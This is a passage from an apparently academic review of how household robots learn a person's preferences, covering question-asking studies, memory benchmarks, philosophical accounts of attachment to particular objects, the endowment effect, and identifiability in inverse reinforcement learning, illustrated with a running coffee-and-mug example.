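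The study had 18 participants, aged 19 to 33, who tidied three sets of five objects in a laboratory furnished like a home. In one round they chose what to teach the robot, in another the robot asked questions after they tidied, and in a third it asked while they tidied. Participants rated the burden of each round from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

| | Person decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
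|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

When the robot asked questions, people didn't have to work out what it needed to know, and when it asked during the task, they didn't have to remember what they had done. Overall workload hardly differed. The results give some support to the objection that questions interrupt people, but the differences in interruption across the three rounds were not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Eleven participants (61%) preferred questions during the task. One said they would rather be interrupted a few times than keep worrying about what they had left out. Others wanted to finish tidying first and answer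 somewhere comfortable. Some of the annoyance came from slow software. For example, the robot was still asking about the first object after a participant had moved on to later ones.

Hu and colleagues did not measure whether what the robot learned was accurate or complete. The participants were also pretending that the laboratory was their home and the objects were theirs, so they must have invented some of their answers. The study therefore shows which way of teaching people liked in one session, but not which one teaches a robot the most about them.

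One reply to the objection about interruptions is that the robot can weigh a question's benefit against how much the interruption would bother the person. With the tin empty and both motives equally likely, its best guess is decaf, which is worth an average of 1 to Ana. If it asks and she answers correctly, it can make the right drink, which is worth 2 if she wants the taste and 1 if she wants the caffeine, or 1.5 on average. The question is worth up to 0.5, so the robot should ask if the interruption would bother her less than that. When the tin is full, the answer wouldn't change what it makes, so the question can wait until she has finished her coffee. Hu and colleagues also recommend that a robot check, just before asking a question, whether it still suits the moment, and let people pause or postpone questions.

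### Using and updating the record

An answer saves Ana trouble only if the robot can use it later. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tested this with language models that controlled a simulated robot. In the first stage, the instruction contained everything the robot needed, including a personal fact such as which white mug was the user's coffee mug. In the second, the robot got a shorter instruction for the same task, such as a request to fetch the coffee mug, and had to remember the rest. The researchers placed similar objects nearby so that the robot couldn't simply guess.

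The best model, GPT-4o, completed 95% of tasks with full instructions, 85% when it needed one memory and 64% when it needed two. The other three large models completed 90–94% with full instructions, 64–67% when they needed one memory and 8–36% when they needed two. The researchers always included the right memories among the five they gave the model, so the failures were in using memories rather than finding them. Giving the models more memories made them less successful. These were 2024 models, and current ones may do much better.

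The models recalled individual objects fairly well but did worse with routines. In one case, the robot had a record that the user kept toys on a bench, but it put them on a table in the TV room because it followed a general judgment about what was sensible instead of this user's preference. The researchers improved every model's results by storing personal facts in a separate graph that links each user to their objects and to the ordered steps of their routines.

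The record can also go out of date. If Ana gives up caffeine on her doctor's advice, a robot with the note "Ana drinks coffee for the caffeine" has no reason to ask again. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 40 simulated users who had unusual preferences, such as herbal tea when drowsy. The agent in the study asks before acting if it can't tell from its notes what to do, and takes a correction afterwards if it gets something wrong. After it had learned each user's preferences, the researchers changed them and let it learn again. The table shows how often this agent and three simpler ones succeeded in household tasks when they had to rely on what they had learned.

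| Agent | With the original preferences | With the changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps no record | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Only asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Only takes corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the agent that only asked did worse than the one with no record. It was confident in its old notes, so it rarely asked, and it had no other way to discover that they were wrong. Corrections accounted for most of the final success. Asking helped mainly by reducing the agent's mistakes while it was still learning.

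Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of mistakes. Suppose there are T requests, a fraction γ of them are ambiguous, and the person's preferences change K times. If the agent asks k questions about each ambiguous request, and each question has m answers that divide the possibilities evenly, the expected number of mistakes is at most about

K + γT / mᵏ

Each change of preference leads to one mistake, which the person then corrects, and each question divides the remaining risk by m. If one morning in ten is ambiguous, the agent asks three yes-or-no questions each time, and the person's preference changes twice in a year, the bound is about seven mistakes for that year. The bound holds if the person corrects the agent at the first mistake after every change and the agent understands the correction, but Ana might drink the wrong coffee without saying anything.

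Corrections can mislead the robot. If Ana says "I'll have tea" when she has a sore throat, the robot might record that she prefers tea. Liang and colleagues' agent runs some risk of this error because it merges new information into an old note when the two are similar enough. One safeguard is to store the circumstances with the fact, so the robot records that Ana had tea on a morning when her throat was sore. Another is to treat an ambiguous answer as weak evidence. In the milk example, the robot could assign a noise variance of 4 to a remark that may apply only to that day, so that the remark counts for no more than one grimace.

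A participant in the EgoAsk study complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what it had remembered. Hu and colleagues recommend that a robot repeat the fact it has stored, including qualifiers such as "usually", and check whether an unclear answer describes one occasion or a lasting habit. People should then be able to correct or delete the entry.

### Acting on a stated preference

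Even an accurate record is of little use if the robot can't act on it. *LIBERO-PeRM* tests this ability with a simulated robot arm. Each of its 312 tasks combines an ordinary job, such as putting a mug on a table, with none, one or two of 37 preferences. Eight of the preferences concern movement, such as keeping away from a certain object. Fourteen concern technique, such as picking a mug up by its handle. The other 15 are facts about the user that affect which object or place the robot should choose. For example, a user who likes to protect table surfaces would want the mug on a coaster. Fifteen people gave the preferences an average rating of 8.35 out of 10 for realism.

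The test gives each attempt a grade of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for how well it satisfies the preference, and a failed task counts as 0. The table shows the results for π0.5, the model that did best without special training, before and after it learned from demonstrations of the preferences.

| Kind of preference | Tasks completed before training | Preference score before training | Tasks completed after training | Preference score after training |
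|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 97.5% | 24.4% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
| Technique | 100% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 76.7% |
| Facts about the user | 19.1% | 19.1% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| All | 66.7% | 37.9% | 85.0% | 82.5% |

Before training, the robot could nearly always complete the task when the preference concerned movement or technique, but it mostly ignored the preference. It failed more often when it had to account for facts about the user, because those facts changed which object or place was correct. Training fixed much of this in scenes where the robot had practised, but in new layouts with the same tasks and preferences, the preference score fell from 82% to 28%. When both the layout and the task were new, performance also stayed far below the level in familiar scenes.

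The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. With about 2,250 demonstrations, using more layouts helped more than using more demonstrations per layout. Including matching tasks without any preference also helped, probably because it let the robot separate the job from the preferred way of doing it. Mixing in ordinary tasks also helped when the instruction only implied the preference, for instance by mentioning that a mug was fresh from the microwave and too hot to touch. In those cases, the preference score was 70% with mixed training and 43% with preference training alone. But mixed training made the robot worse at following preferences about movement.

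The robot had more trouble with combinations of preferences. After learning two preferences separately, it satisfied both together 25% of the time. When it had learned one preference both alone and combined with a second, it never followed the second alone. When a preference conflicted with the task, the robot completed the task in 33% of attempts, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in 38%. The benchmark doesn't test whether a robot would ask which mattered more, as a person probably would.

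LIBERO-PeRM gives the robot every preference in words, as an explicit statement or a hint in the instruction, so the robot never has to infer one from someone's past actions. The results therefore apply to a robot that Ana has already told what she wants, and even that robot may fail when she rearranges the kitchen.

### What people cannot put into words

How much a robot learns from a direct question depends on how well people know their own minds. If Ana thinks she drinks coffee for the caffeine but mostly wants company, her honest answer will mislead the robot. The figures in the table of questions apply if she is right about her motive 95% of the time. If she is right only 70% of the time, asking whether she drinks coffee mainly for the caffeine yields 0.12 bits instead of 0.71. Below about 81%, the robot learns more by offering her decaf and tea and seeing which she takes.

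The robot can therefore ask for choices instead of reasons, as Sadigh and colleagues did with trajectories. It can also ask about plain facts, which people may know but not think to mention. One participant in the EgoAsk study hadn't considered explaining what different cups were for until the robot asked. Another realised that the robot needed to know how and where they used a laptop, and said they would hardly have volunteered this. Ana could easily say which mug she uses every day, even if she couldn't explain why.

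*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) further reduces what the person has to explain. The robot watches which tasks someone does alone and which they ask for help with. It rates each task's physical and mental demands, such as how much walking or remembering it takes, using a model that interprets images and text. From these ratings, it learns what kinds of work the person prefers to hand over. When a request is vague, the robot lists tasks the person might mean and scores each by multiplying its relevance to the situation by the learned preference for help with such tasks. It then asks about the highest-scoring task, such as whether to fetch a cup, and the person only has to accept or choose something else. Aliasghari and Nejat report that this method led the robot to suggest tasks with demands similar to those of tasks people had previously asked for help with.

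If Ana asks for "some help with breakfast", such a robot might offer to fetch a heavy pan because she has often asked it to lift things. But it compares tasks only by how demanding they are. Grinding beans and slicing bread may take about the same effort, so the robot would be equally likely to offer help with either, even if Ana enjoys the grinding and would happily give up the slicing. It would also rate washing the blue mug the same as washing any other mug.

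## Valuing a particular thing and not just its qualities

Suppose Ana's blue mug has a chip in the rim, so the robot buys an undamaged one of the same model and throws the old one away. Apart from the chip, the new mug matches the old one in everything the robot could measure, but Ana is upset because she was attached to the old mug. A better estimate of how much she likes blue mugs wouldn't have prevented this.

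In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. He distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount or type of value in it. People can value it as the particular valuable thing it is. For example, they may not want someone to destroy a fine statue to make a slightly finer one. They can also value it for its special relation to them, as Cohen valued his favourite pencil eraser, although he didn't consider it especially valuable.

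Ana's mug is probably more like the eraser than the statue, since few other people would want it. But the robot faces the same difficulty with a mug as with a statue. We can call both cases *particular valuing*, which means that the person values that particular thing, so an equally good duplicate would not replace it.

Ana isn't necessarily making a mistake that the robot should correct. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* (Kirwin, 2023) argues that people can properly differ in what they value, even if value exists independently of their attitudes, because their histories have taught them to notice different things. For example, one person may see a tree where another sees her mother's beloved old oak.

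### Reasons to keep what something else could replace

Cohen thinks that someone who happily replaces a fine statue with a slightly better one has treated the first as a mere container for beauty. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) agrees that people should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but denies that this requires people to keep those things. Suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and lose it in acquiring another of her dresses, equally valuable in the same way. Nebel doubts that you have more to regret than you would if the dresses were merely useful.

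Cohen's principle also seems to protect too much, since nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a slightly better one could take its place. The principle also favours whatever exists now. In one of Nebel's examples, Cohen's college changes radically but can still reverse the changes. If the new version has any value of its own, the principle gives the college a reason to preserve that version but none to restore the old one.

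Nebel considers Samuel Scheffler's alternative view that people have reason to preserve the valuable things they themselves value, because valuing something involves attachment to it. Nebel objects that this leaves out great artworks and ecosystems that nobody values. He thinks some things are worth caring about for their own sake, certainly people and perhaps artworks and ecosystems, and that we have reason to preserve them because preservation is good for them. He argues that creating a replacement doesn't compensate for the loss, because the replacement would not have been worse off if it had never existed.

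Nebel's view is about what deserves preservation, whoever cares about it, but a robot that has to learn what Ana values needs a view closer to Scheffler's. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) extends Scheffler's view to ordinary objects such as the eraser and explains attachment by familiarity, which builds up as people spend time and attention on a thing. Attachment outlasts the thing and usually fades slowly. On this account, if Ana's housemate smashed the mug this morning, the robot should glue it back together today, but if the robot found the pieces in the attic ten years later, Ana might prefer the mug she had used since.

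### Different ways of valuing

Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. Ana uses her coffee beans, treasures her mug and enjoys her housemate's company. More beans fully make up for the ones she has used, but nine more mugs would not make up for losing the blue one. If the robot had one number for the beans and another for the mug, it could tell which Ana valued more, but not which to stock up on and which to protect.

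If people value things in such different ways, some comparisons may have no answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which draws on Anderson's work, describes "preferential gaps", in which a person prefers neither option but doesn't value them equally either. Suppose Ana is moving abroad, has room for either the mug or her grandmother's recipe book, and can't say which she would rather take. If she valued them equally, tucking a £5 note into the recipe book would make her choose it, but she may well still be unable to decide. A single-number reward can't represent a preferential gap, because it makes one option better or makes them equal, and a small bonus always breaks a tie.

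Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences of this kind. They also list ways to represent such preferences, such as giving each option a range of values or several separate scores. But they accept that in narrow decisions, such as buying groceries, people are usually willing to weigh everything on one scale. A single number may therefore be enough for choosing between decaf and tea.

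### Two identical mugs

Suppose the robot's reward function gives a mug 1 for being blue, 1 for being the right size and −0.3 for a chip. The weight for the chip comes from the robot's population prior, because most people dislike chipped mugs. The old, chipped mug scores 1.7 and the new one 2.0, so the robot counts the replacement as a gain of 0.3. An exact duplicate of the old mug, chip included, would also score 1.7. Changing the weights or replacing the weighted sum with a neural network wouldn't give the old mug and its duplicate different scores, because any function gives the same output for the same inputs.

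More evidence of the same kind can make the problem worse. If the robot can explain Ana's choices only by a mug's features, it will conclude from watching her use the blue mug for thirty mornings that she likes blue, or that she likes chips. It might then buy more blue mugs or, at worst, chip the white ones.

An exact duplicate on the shelf would expose the error. Under the Boltzmann choice rule, a robot that scores the two mugs equally expects Ana to take each of them half the time. If she takes the old one ten mornings in a row, the probability of this is 1 in 1,024, whatever weights the robot tries. (It would have to keep swapping their places, in case she was just reaching for the usual spot.)

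One repair is to give each object its own term in the reward:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s) + b₁x₁(s) + … + bₙxₙ(s)

Here xⱼ is 1 if object j is in use and 0 if it isn't, and bⱼ is what that object is worth to Ana beyond its features. Suppose b is 3 for the old mug and α = 1. She then chooses it over the duplicate with probability 0.95 on any one morning and 0.62 on all ten, so her ten choices are about 630 times as likely as they would be if the two mugs scored equally. The old mug now scores 4.7, and replacing it with the unchipped one would lower the score by 2.7.

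The drawback is that the robot can't use what it learns about one mug to value any other mug, or Ana's scarf or recipe book. After observing many objects, it could estimate how strongly she tends to become attached to things, much as a hierarchical model estimates how widely tastes vary, but it still couldn't tell which of the objects it hadn't observed mattered to her. Features are useful because they let the robot apply what it has learned to objects it has never seen.

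Relational features, such as "a gift" or "used for ten years", are a compromise. They describe an object's history with Ana, so a new mug from the shop lacks them, but other objects in her home may share them. The table compares the three approaches.

| What the reward depends on | Would an identical new mug replace the old one? | Would a twin from the same friend, used just as long, replace it? | What the robot learns about other objects |
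|---|---|---|---|
| Visible features | Yes | Yes | Ana may like other blue things |
| Visible and relational features | No | Yes | Ana may want to keep other gifts |
| Visible features and a term for each object | No | No | Nothing about her attachment to them |

Relational features may often be enough. Matthes (2013), in *Engaging with the Past*, argues that many things people value for their history are replaceable, because they are worth valuing for the connection with the past that they provide. If Ana treasures the mug because it was her grandmother's, another of her grandmother's mugs might replace it. Nebel's example of the two dresses supports the same conclusion.

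But relational features are only a rough guide to attachment. Quigley notes that familiarity depends on attention as well as time. Someone absorbed in work could live in a house for years without becoming attached to it, while someone who spent a few weeks rebuilding a car's engine could become deeply familiar with the car. Ana may also have used her kettle for ten years without becoming attached to it.

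The robot could predict each object's own term from relational features, such as whether it was a gift, and correct the prediction as evidence came in. If being a gift adds 1 on average and the mug's own term is 3, the remaining 2 is specific to the mug, and the robot would start a new gift's term at 1. To learn this split, the robot has to see how she treats several gifts, because her choices about the mug would look the same if every gift were worth an extra 3 to her.

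Even a correct term for the mug may not capture what it means for something to be irreplaceable. Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, examines the idea that Cohen's bias gives an existing thing x some extra value, Δ(x), on top of its qualities. A replacement y should then take its place if

y − x > Δ(x)

For Ana's mug, Δ is 3, so any mug whose features score above 4.7 should replace it. Cohen could accept this, since the bias he defends isn't absolute. Bader's more serious objection is that the replacement gains extra value of its own once it exists. If Ana eventually becomes as attached to the new mug as she was to the old one, it will score 5.0, and a robot that plans far enough ahead could again count the replacement as a gain.

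That reasoning seems wrong even if the forecast is right. Quigley imagines someone who has spent years designing a dream home. Giving them a very different and slightly better house would seem disrespectful, even if they would reliably come to value it slightly more. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that changes what they want. A designer could forbid the robot to count attachments that its own actions would create, but this would be a rule about how to treat Ana, not an estimate of what the mug is worth to her. Bader similarly suggests that thinking of existing things as having a status that people should respect is more promising than assigning them extra value.

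### What people charge for a mug

People ask more for a mug they own than others will pay for it, which might look like evidence that they value that particular mug. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler measured this difference in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990). In one experiment, 44 Cornell students first traded tokens that the experimenters would exchange for fixed sums of money, and they traded about as often as economic theory predicts. The experimenters then gave half the students university mugs that cost $6 each at the bookstore. Owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the others marked the prices at which they would buy.

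The experimenters had handed out the 22 mugs without regard to who wanted one, so about 11 should have been sold. In each of four rounds, between one and four were. The median owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, while the median buyer would pay $2.25 to $2.75.

Kahneman and colleagues added a group of choosers in two further experiments to find out whether owners were reluctant to sell or buyers were reluctant to spend. Choosers didn't own a mug and said, for each price, whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Like the sellers, they would end up with one or the other.

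| Median value of the mug | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students at Simon Fraser University | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students at the University of British Columbia | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Sellers valued the mug at least twice as highly as choosers, so most of the gap came from reluctance to give it up. This is the *endowment effect*. Kahneman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Knetsch in which 56% of students chose a mug over a chocolate bar when offered either. Among students who already had one of the two, 89% of those with the mug kept it, and only 10% of those with the chocolate exchanged it for a mug. To predict such choices, a robot has to include what the person already owns in its description of the situation.

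Franciosi and colleagues (1996) pointed out that one of the experiments did not control for an income effect. Sellers had received a free mug, which made them slightly richer than the buyers, who had to spend their own money. The income effect doesn't explain the difference between sellers and choosers. Researchers also disagree about whether the effect of owning the mug comes from a dislike of losses or from ownership itself.

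A higher selling price doesn't show that an owner values that particular mug. The students had only just received their mugs, and Kahneman and colleagues say that sentimental attachment cannot explain the results. They also reason that an owner won't be reluctant to sell if a perfect substitute is available for less, which implies that the owner just wants to have a mug of that kind. To test for particular valuing, the experimenters would have had to offer each owner an identical mug in exchange. The students would probably have agreed or not cared, while Ana would refuse. She might still sell her mug for £200, so her willingness to sell wouldn't show that she would accept a duplicate.

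A robot would learn more about Ana's attachment to an object by asking whether she would mind an identical replacement than by noticing that she is reluctant to part with it. If it took every such reluctance as a sign of attachment, it could never clear out a cupboard, because it would conclude that she treasured nearly everything she owned.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems that help people across many areas of life. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the person's reasons, and without those a robot is unlikely to predict what she would want in a new situation. A robot that knows Ana prefers the blue mug to the white ones still doesn't know whether to glue, copy or replace the blue one when it breaks.

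They propose modelling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates the options using separate concepts, such as beauty or usefulness, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then acts. She may form a preference only when she has to weigh them. Ana, for example, may have had no preference between the mug and the recipe book until she had to pack.

The robot could treat each of these concepts as another feature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this but think it oversimplifies what the concepts mean. For example, judging whether an action was helpful to someone requires working out what that person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. "Keepsake" is similar, because whether the mug is one depends on what it means to Ana. Language models have learned a good deal about how people use such words, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest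 building that knowledge into more structured models of how people decide.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should aim to meet standards that people agree a good assistant should meet, rather than aim to satisfy its user's preferences. One standard might be that a household robot never throws away someone's belongings without asking. This would protect the mug on the robot's first day, before it had learned anything about Ana. But the robot would also ask her many questions about empty jars, and it would still have to learn what she cares about to ask fewer.

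Supporters of reward learning can reply that a rich enough reward function could encode all of these attitudes. If the robot's description of a situation includes every object's identity and history, the reward can depend on whether this is the mug that Ana's friend gave her and whether the robot asked before moving it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a function that scores whole histories can represent preferences that extend over time, such as the desire to keep a promise. But no function that gives each history a single number can represent a preferential gap.

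Accepting this reply also means accepting that visible features are not enough, so designers have to decide which identities and relations to include before the robot can learn how much they matter. It also takes away some of the appeal of reward functions, which, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, are useful in practice largely because engineers make them compact. If reward functions can be arbitrarily complex, a person's behaviour does little to narrow them down. For example, one such function assigns 1 to the exact thirty mornings that the robot watched and 0 to every other possible month. It accounts for everything Ana did, but it doesn't help the robot decide what to do if the mug breaks.

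## How much a rational person's behaviour leaves undetermined

A reward function that gives 1 to the thirty mornings the robot watched and 0 to every other month is an extreme case of a general problem. Researchers call this problem *identifiability*, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function. To rule out human error, suppose that Ana always makes the best choice, that the robot knows she does, and that it can watch her indefinitely. It still can't work out her reward function from her ordinary mornings.

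Some of the ambiguity is easy to see. Any constant reward, such as the all-zero reward that passed Ng and Russell's test, fits whatever Ana does. So does a reward of 1 for whatever she usually does and 0 for anything else. Multiplying all her rewards by ten doesn't change her best choices either. This *rescaling* hardly matters to a robot that serves only Ana, because it affects everything she cares about equally. It would matter if the robot had to judge whether Ana or her housemate wanted the last cup of coffee more.

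Under the maximum entropy model, a constant reward doesn't fit all behaviour, because a person who valued everything equally would choose at random, and Ana clearly doesn't. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers often cite the constant reward as if it proved the whole problem hopeless.

### The noise of the grinder

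A subtler ambiguity is more harmful. Suppose Ana dislikes the noise of grinding beans, whoever grinds them, so grinding has a reward of −1. The drink is worth +3 to her. Ignoring discounting, a morning with coffee is worth 2 and walking away from the kitchen is worth 0, so she makes coffee.

Suppose the robot has instead learned a reward of +1 for grinding and +1 for drinking. The two still add up to 2 and walking away is worth 0, so she should still make coffee. This reward function fits her behaviour as well as the true one, but it describes someone who enjoys grinding.

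Ground coffee then becomes available in a packet. Opening the packet is worth 0 to Ana, so by her true reward the packet is better, at 3 compared with 2 for the beans. The robot has never seen her open a packet, and it also scores that action 0. By its learned reward, the packet is worth 1 and the beans are worth 2, so it keeps grinding beans.

The two reward functions are related by *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ that gives each situation a number, and change the reward to

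r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where s′ is the situation that follows and E averages over the possibilities. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this never changes the best policy. Apart from rescaling, they found no other change that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. In Ana's kitchen, let γ be 1, and let Φ be 2 when there is ground coffee ready and 0 otherwise. Grinding becomes −1 + 2 − 0 = 1, and drinking becomes 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. In effect, the new reward function pays Ana 2 of the drink's value in advance, when she grinds the beans, and takes it back when she drinks.

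This is why the robot chooses wrongly with the packet, even though it scores opening it at 0, which is exactly what opening it is worth to her. On the learned scale, the score for any action that produces ground coffee should include the advance payment, so opening the packet should score +2. The total would then have been 3, and the robot would have chosen correctly. But the robot cannot detect that its scale includes an advance payment.

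The plain version, with +1 for every step, also depends on each step happening only once. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the number of steps is fixed or otherwise controlled. If Ana could grind extra batches she didn't need, a reward of +1 per step would lead her to keep grinding. Seeing her stop after one batch would let the robot rule out that reward, but not a reward of +1 for the first batch and −1 for any further one, which is what potential shaping gives.

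### What stays open when the person sometimes slips

A person who occasionally makes a worse choice gives the robot more information, because how often she does so shows how much better one option is than another. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out exactly what remains undetermined in that case, under certain assumptions.

- There are finitely many situations and actions.
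- The robot knows the discount factor γ and how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another.
- Ana maximises her discounted reward plus a bonus for varied choices, and the robot knows the size of the bonus, λ.
- The robot has watched her long enough to know the probability π(a | s) of every action in every situation, and none of these is zero.

Now choose any function v that gives each situation a number. Exactly one reward function makes Ana's behaviour optimal and makes v(s) the total value she can expect from situation s onward:

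r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Her behaviour fixes the first term but leaves v undetermined, so all the reward functions that fit differ from one another by potential shaping. If the kitchen has ten situations with four actions in each, her reward function consists of 40 numbers. Her behaviour provides only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves ten undetermined, one for each situation, however long the robot watches. (If it also had to learn how reliably she chooses, even more reward functions would fit.) Kang traces the same result in economics to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous situations and actions, and adds that rewards are also undetermined in situations the person never reaches. For example, if there has never been a packet in Ana's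 cupboard, her reward for opening one is undetermined.

The simplest choice is to set v to the same number everywhere. The reward for an action is then the logarithm of how often Ana takes it, plus a constant, so the robot treats anything she does often as something she enjoys. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly make this choice, which amounts to assuming that people consider only the next reward.

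The table lists four of the infinitely many reward functions that fit the grinding example. It includes the action of leaving ground coffee unused, which Ana does only by mistake. The last two columns give her total reward if she opens a packet and if she keeps trying with a worn grinder that works only one time in four.

| What Ana is like | Grinding | Drinking | Leaving ground coffee unused | Total: beans | Total: packet | Total: worn grinder |
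|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes grinding | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Doesn't mind grinding, dislikes waste | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Enjoys grinding, dislikes waste more | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Loves grinding, hates waste, doesn't care for the drink | 2 | 0 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

As long as the kitchen stays the same, all four descriptions predict the same behaviour, including the same mistakes. With λ = 1, each implies that Ana leaves ground coffee unused about one time in 21. None of them is absurd, since plenty of people like the smell of fresh grounds and hate throwing food away.

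### When the ambiguity matters

A robot that only has to make coffee in an unchanged kitchen could use any row of the table. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test, which is that an ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that use. The paper found that nearly all the common sources of data are good enough for computing the best policy in the same environment.

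Error-free rankings give the order of the options but not the distances between them. If the robot knows only that Ana prefers coffee to tea and tea to nothing, it can't decide between making tea and using a machine that produces coffee half the time and nothing otherwise. Choices that include mistakes would give the robot more information, provided the mistakes follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact pattern of the mistakes. They also find that recordings of perfectly optimal behaviour leave more of a person's preferences undetermined than almost any other source.

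What a robot has learned about a person's rewards can mislead it in a new environment. Suppose a coffee machine makes a good cup half the time and a bad cup otherwise, and Ana drinks whatever comes out. A good cup could be worth 4 to her and a bad one 0, or a good cup 1 and a bad one 3. Either way, pressing the button is worth 2 on average, so the robot can't tell which is true by watching her press it. If someone repairs the machine so that it always makes a good cup, pressing the button is worth 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on outcomes, the learned reward can take practically any value wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones. If rewards depend only on the situation and the action, this ambiguity disappears, but the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

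They also show which comparisons would help. If Ana compares whole mornings that start the same way, the robot learns nothing about how the value is divided between the steps, because the rows of the table agree on every whole morning in the original kitchen. If she compares short fragments, such as grinding against doing nothing, the robot can recover the reward for every possible step with enough answers. But she has to judge the grinding by itself and ignore the coffee it leads to, which people may find hard.

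### Watching the person in different circumstances

Changing the environment can resolve the ambiguity. The worn grinder takes four attempts on average, so if Ana dislikes grinding, she would lose 1 by persisting and should give up at once. In the other three rows of the table she should keep going, so if she gives up, the robot can rule out all three. If she follows the maximum entropy model, the robot can even work out the exact reward for grinding from how often she gives up.

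Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If the robot sees behaviour under the same reward in two environments, it can determine that reward up to a constant, provided that no potential other than a constant one could go undetected in both. Seeing behaviour under two different discount rates can also be enough. If Ana valued each later step at only a quarter of the one before, grinding would be worth −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 to her and she wouldn't do it, whereas someone who enjoyed grinding still would. But one person doesn't have two discount rates, so the robot would have to rely on different environments to learn Ana's reward.

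Small differences between environments are of little practical use. A grinder that fails one time in a hundred is a large enough difference in principle, but Cao and colleagues point out that when environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

Not every change helps. Kim and colleagues treat the problem as a set of equations, with one equation for each sequence of actions and one unknown for each step. Ana's kitchen has three sequences (grind and drink, grind and leave the coffee, walk away) and four unknown rewards (for grinding, drinking, leaving the coffee and walking away). Adding a packet gives the robot new evidence but also a new unknown, the reward for opening it. If Ana takes the packet, she may dislike grinding, or she may like grinding and like opening packets even more.

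They also give an example in which chance alone determines what happens next. A person then behaves the same way whether or not they care about the outcome, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. Ana may value her housemate's company above everything else at breakfast. But if the housemate turns up or stays in bed regardless of what Ana does, a robot can't learn this by watching her make coffee.

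A deadline can take the place of a second environment. In the last minute before Ana leaves for work, she has no later coffee to look forward to, so her choices reflect only immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues show that with a deadline and enough variety in the possible actions, the robot can recover a reward that stays the same over time. However, it has to know in advance what each final situation is worth to her. The value of leaving the house with ground coffee in the grinder, for example, depends on how much she minds waste, which the robot doesn't yet know.

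### Letting the robot choose the circumstances

The robot learns faster if it can arrange the situations itself. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) describes a person who brings the same underlying rewards to many tasks, such as getting coffee and driving to work. These rewards are unknown to the robot, and each task adds a known reward to them. When the robot can choose the tasks, it can find each unknown reward by repeatedly halving the range of values it could have.

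1. Give the person a simple choice between staying in a situation and moving to a reference situation worth 0.
2. Add a known bonus, positive or negative, for staying.
3. If they stay, the situation is worth at least minus the bonus to them. If they leave, it is worth at most that.
4. Set the next bonus in the middle of the remaining range, and repeat.

For a reward between −1 and 1, seven rounds narrow the width of the range from 2 to about 0.016. In Ana's case, the robot could offer her a little money to sit through the noise of the grinder with no coffee at the end, then raise or lower the offer. The number of rounds doesn't grow with the number of situations, but only because the theorem assumes that the person shows what they would do in every situation in each round. Ana would have to go through a separate series of offers for each situation.

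When the robot can't choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues aim only to limit its mistakes. The robot acts on the weights at the centre of the region that still fits the person's demonstrations. Each time it makes a mistake, the person demonstrates what they wanted, and the algorithm cuts away about half of the region. For four features, with weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula in their proof guarantees at most about 175 mistakes. If every morning is the same, the robot learns almost nothing about Ana's reward, but it can copy her and make no further mistakes.

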